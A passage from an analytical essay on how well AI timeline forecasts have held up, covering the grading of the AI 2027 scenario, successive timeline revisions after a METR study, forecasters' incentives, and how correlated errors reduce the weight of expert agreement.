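Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. Todd reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous problem in about 2054, four years later than previous respondents had predicted. OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem less than two years after the survey. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

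Todd's comparison covers a period in which AI sped up, which makes whoever was most optimistic at the start look better, whereas a comparison covering the 1960s would have made the sceptics look better. Counts of hits are also hard to interpret without probabilities for the predictions. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has published its own record since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is excellent if the predictions were bold but poor if they were safe.

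### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a year in which AI first automates coding and then improves itself to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same authors at the AI Futures Project, compared the actual change in each quantity with the predicted change and put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the prediction.

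AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a grade of 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned compute, so the forecasters averaged by category instead. Progress on time horizons was 66% as fast as in the curve they had originally published, which contained an error, and 104% as fast as in a curve from the underlying model.

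Their grades and forecasts then changed quickly. The table shows successive central forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. Most are for the Automated Coder, the coding milestone in the group's model.

| Date | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo's central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Somewhat slower | Automated Coder in late 2029 |
| February 2026 | About 65% of the pace | Automated Coder in 2029 |
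| April 2026 | Not graded | Automated Coder in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of the pace | Automated Coder in November 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI's effect on research five months ahead | An AI better than a whole team of top researchers, probably in 2027 |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the December forecast as a delay, with superintelligence in 2034. Eight months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade. The three still disagreed widely. Lifland's range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

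METR's study of Anthropic produced the biggest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November at under 4%. They wrote that the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions about why. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

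*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered other experts who had changed their minds and now thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of this shift but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

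His complaint has some force, but it is reasonable to wait for an outside check on a company's claims about itself. The revision is weaker in relying so heavily on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the share is as low as Tadepalli's argument implies, AI has sped up progress only about 1.4 times, and the old model was less wrong than its makers think.

### Stakes and influence

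Sarma and colleagues complain that too few forecasts about AGI have reached their dates for anyone to judge their calibration. Forecasters can address this by predicting nearer events, and the AI 2027 grades show that this can work. But those grades cover only the early part of the scenario, and the disputed part comes later.

Experts may also have a stake in what they predict. Company staff gain from excitement about AI, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to take the risk seriously enough to pace or pause development. These interests don't make their forecasts wrong. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had less to gain. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecast dates later in December 2025, though earlier dates would have served its cause better.

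Forecasts can change what they predict. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that JD Vance, the US vice-president, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview about the AI race with China. If such a scenario convinces governments that a race is on, they may spend more and bring about transformative AI sooner. If it frightens them into a pause, transformative AI arrives later, and the forecast looks wrong because people believed it. Lifland and colleagues deal with this by forecasting what happens if nobody deliberately slows down. That condition is sensible, but if governments do intervene to slow development, nobody will be able to check the forecast.

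### Whether agreement is independent evidence

Surveys, forecasting platforms and models of compute have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat these as independent methods, whose agreement strengthens the signal. How much it strengthens it depends on whether the forecasters make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is c, their average is worth as much as this number of fully independent forecasters:

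n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the group is equivalent to about nine independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, it is equivalent to just under two, and adding more forecasters would never bring that number above two.

Nobody has measured how correlated TAI forecasts are, but there are signs that the correlation is high. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed cited METR's time horizons, which the AI Futures Project also used for its dates. In November, several forecasters revised their views within days of the same METR report. The 2023 survey came before METR published its trend, so the trend can't have caused that shift, but the respondents had all just seen the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

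Experts don't simply follow the trend, however. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This disagreement shows that experts add their own judgement, but also that the shared data don't settle the question. Agreement is most informative when it comes from people with different evidence, such as METR's staff, who had expected to find little acceleration inside Anthropic and found a good deal. When a thousand researchers change their forecast dates after seeing the same products and graphs, most of the evidence is in the products and graphs, and treating the forecasts as separate evidence counts much of it twice.
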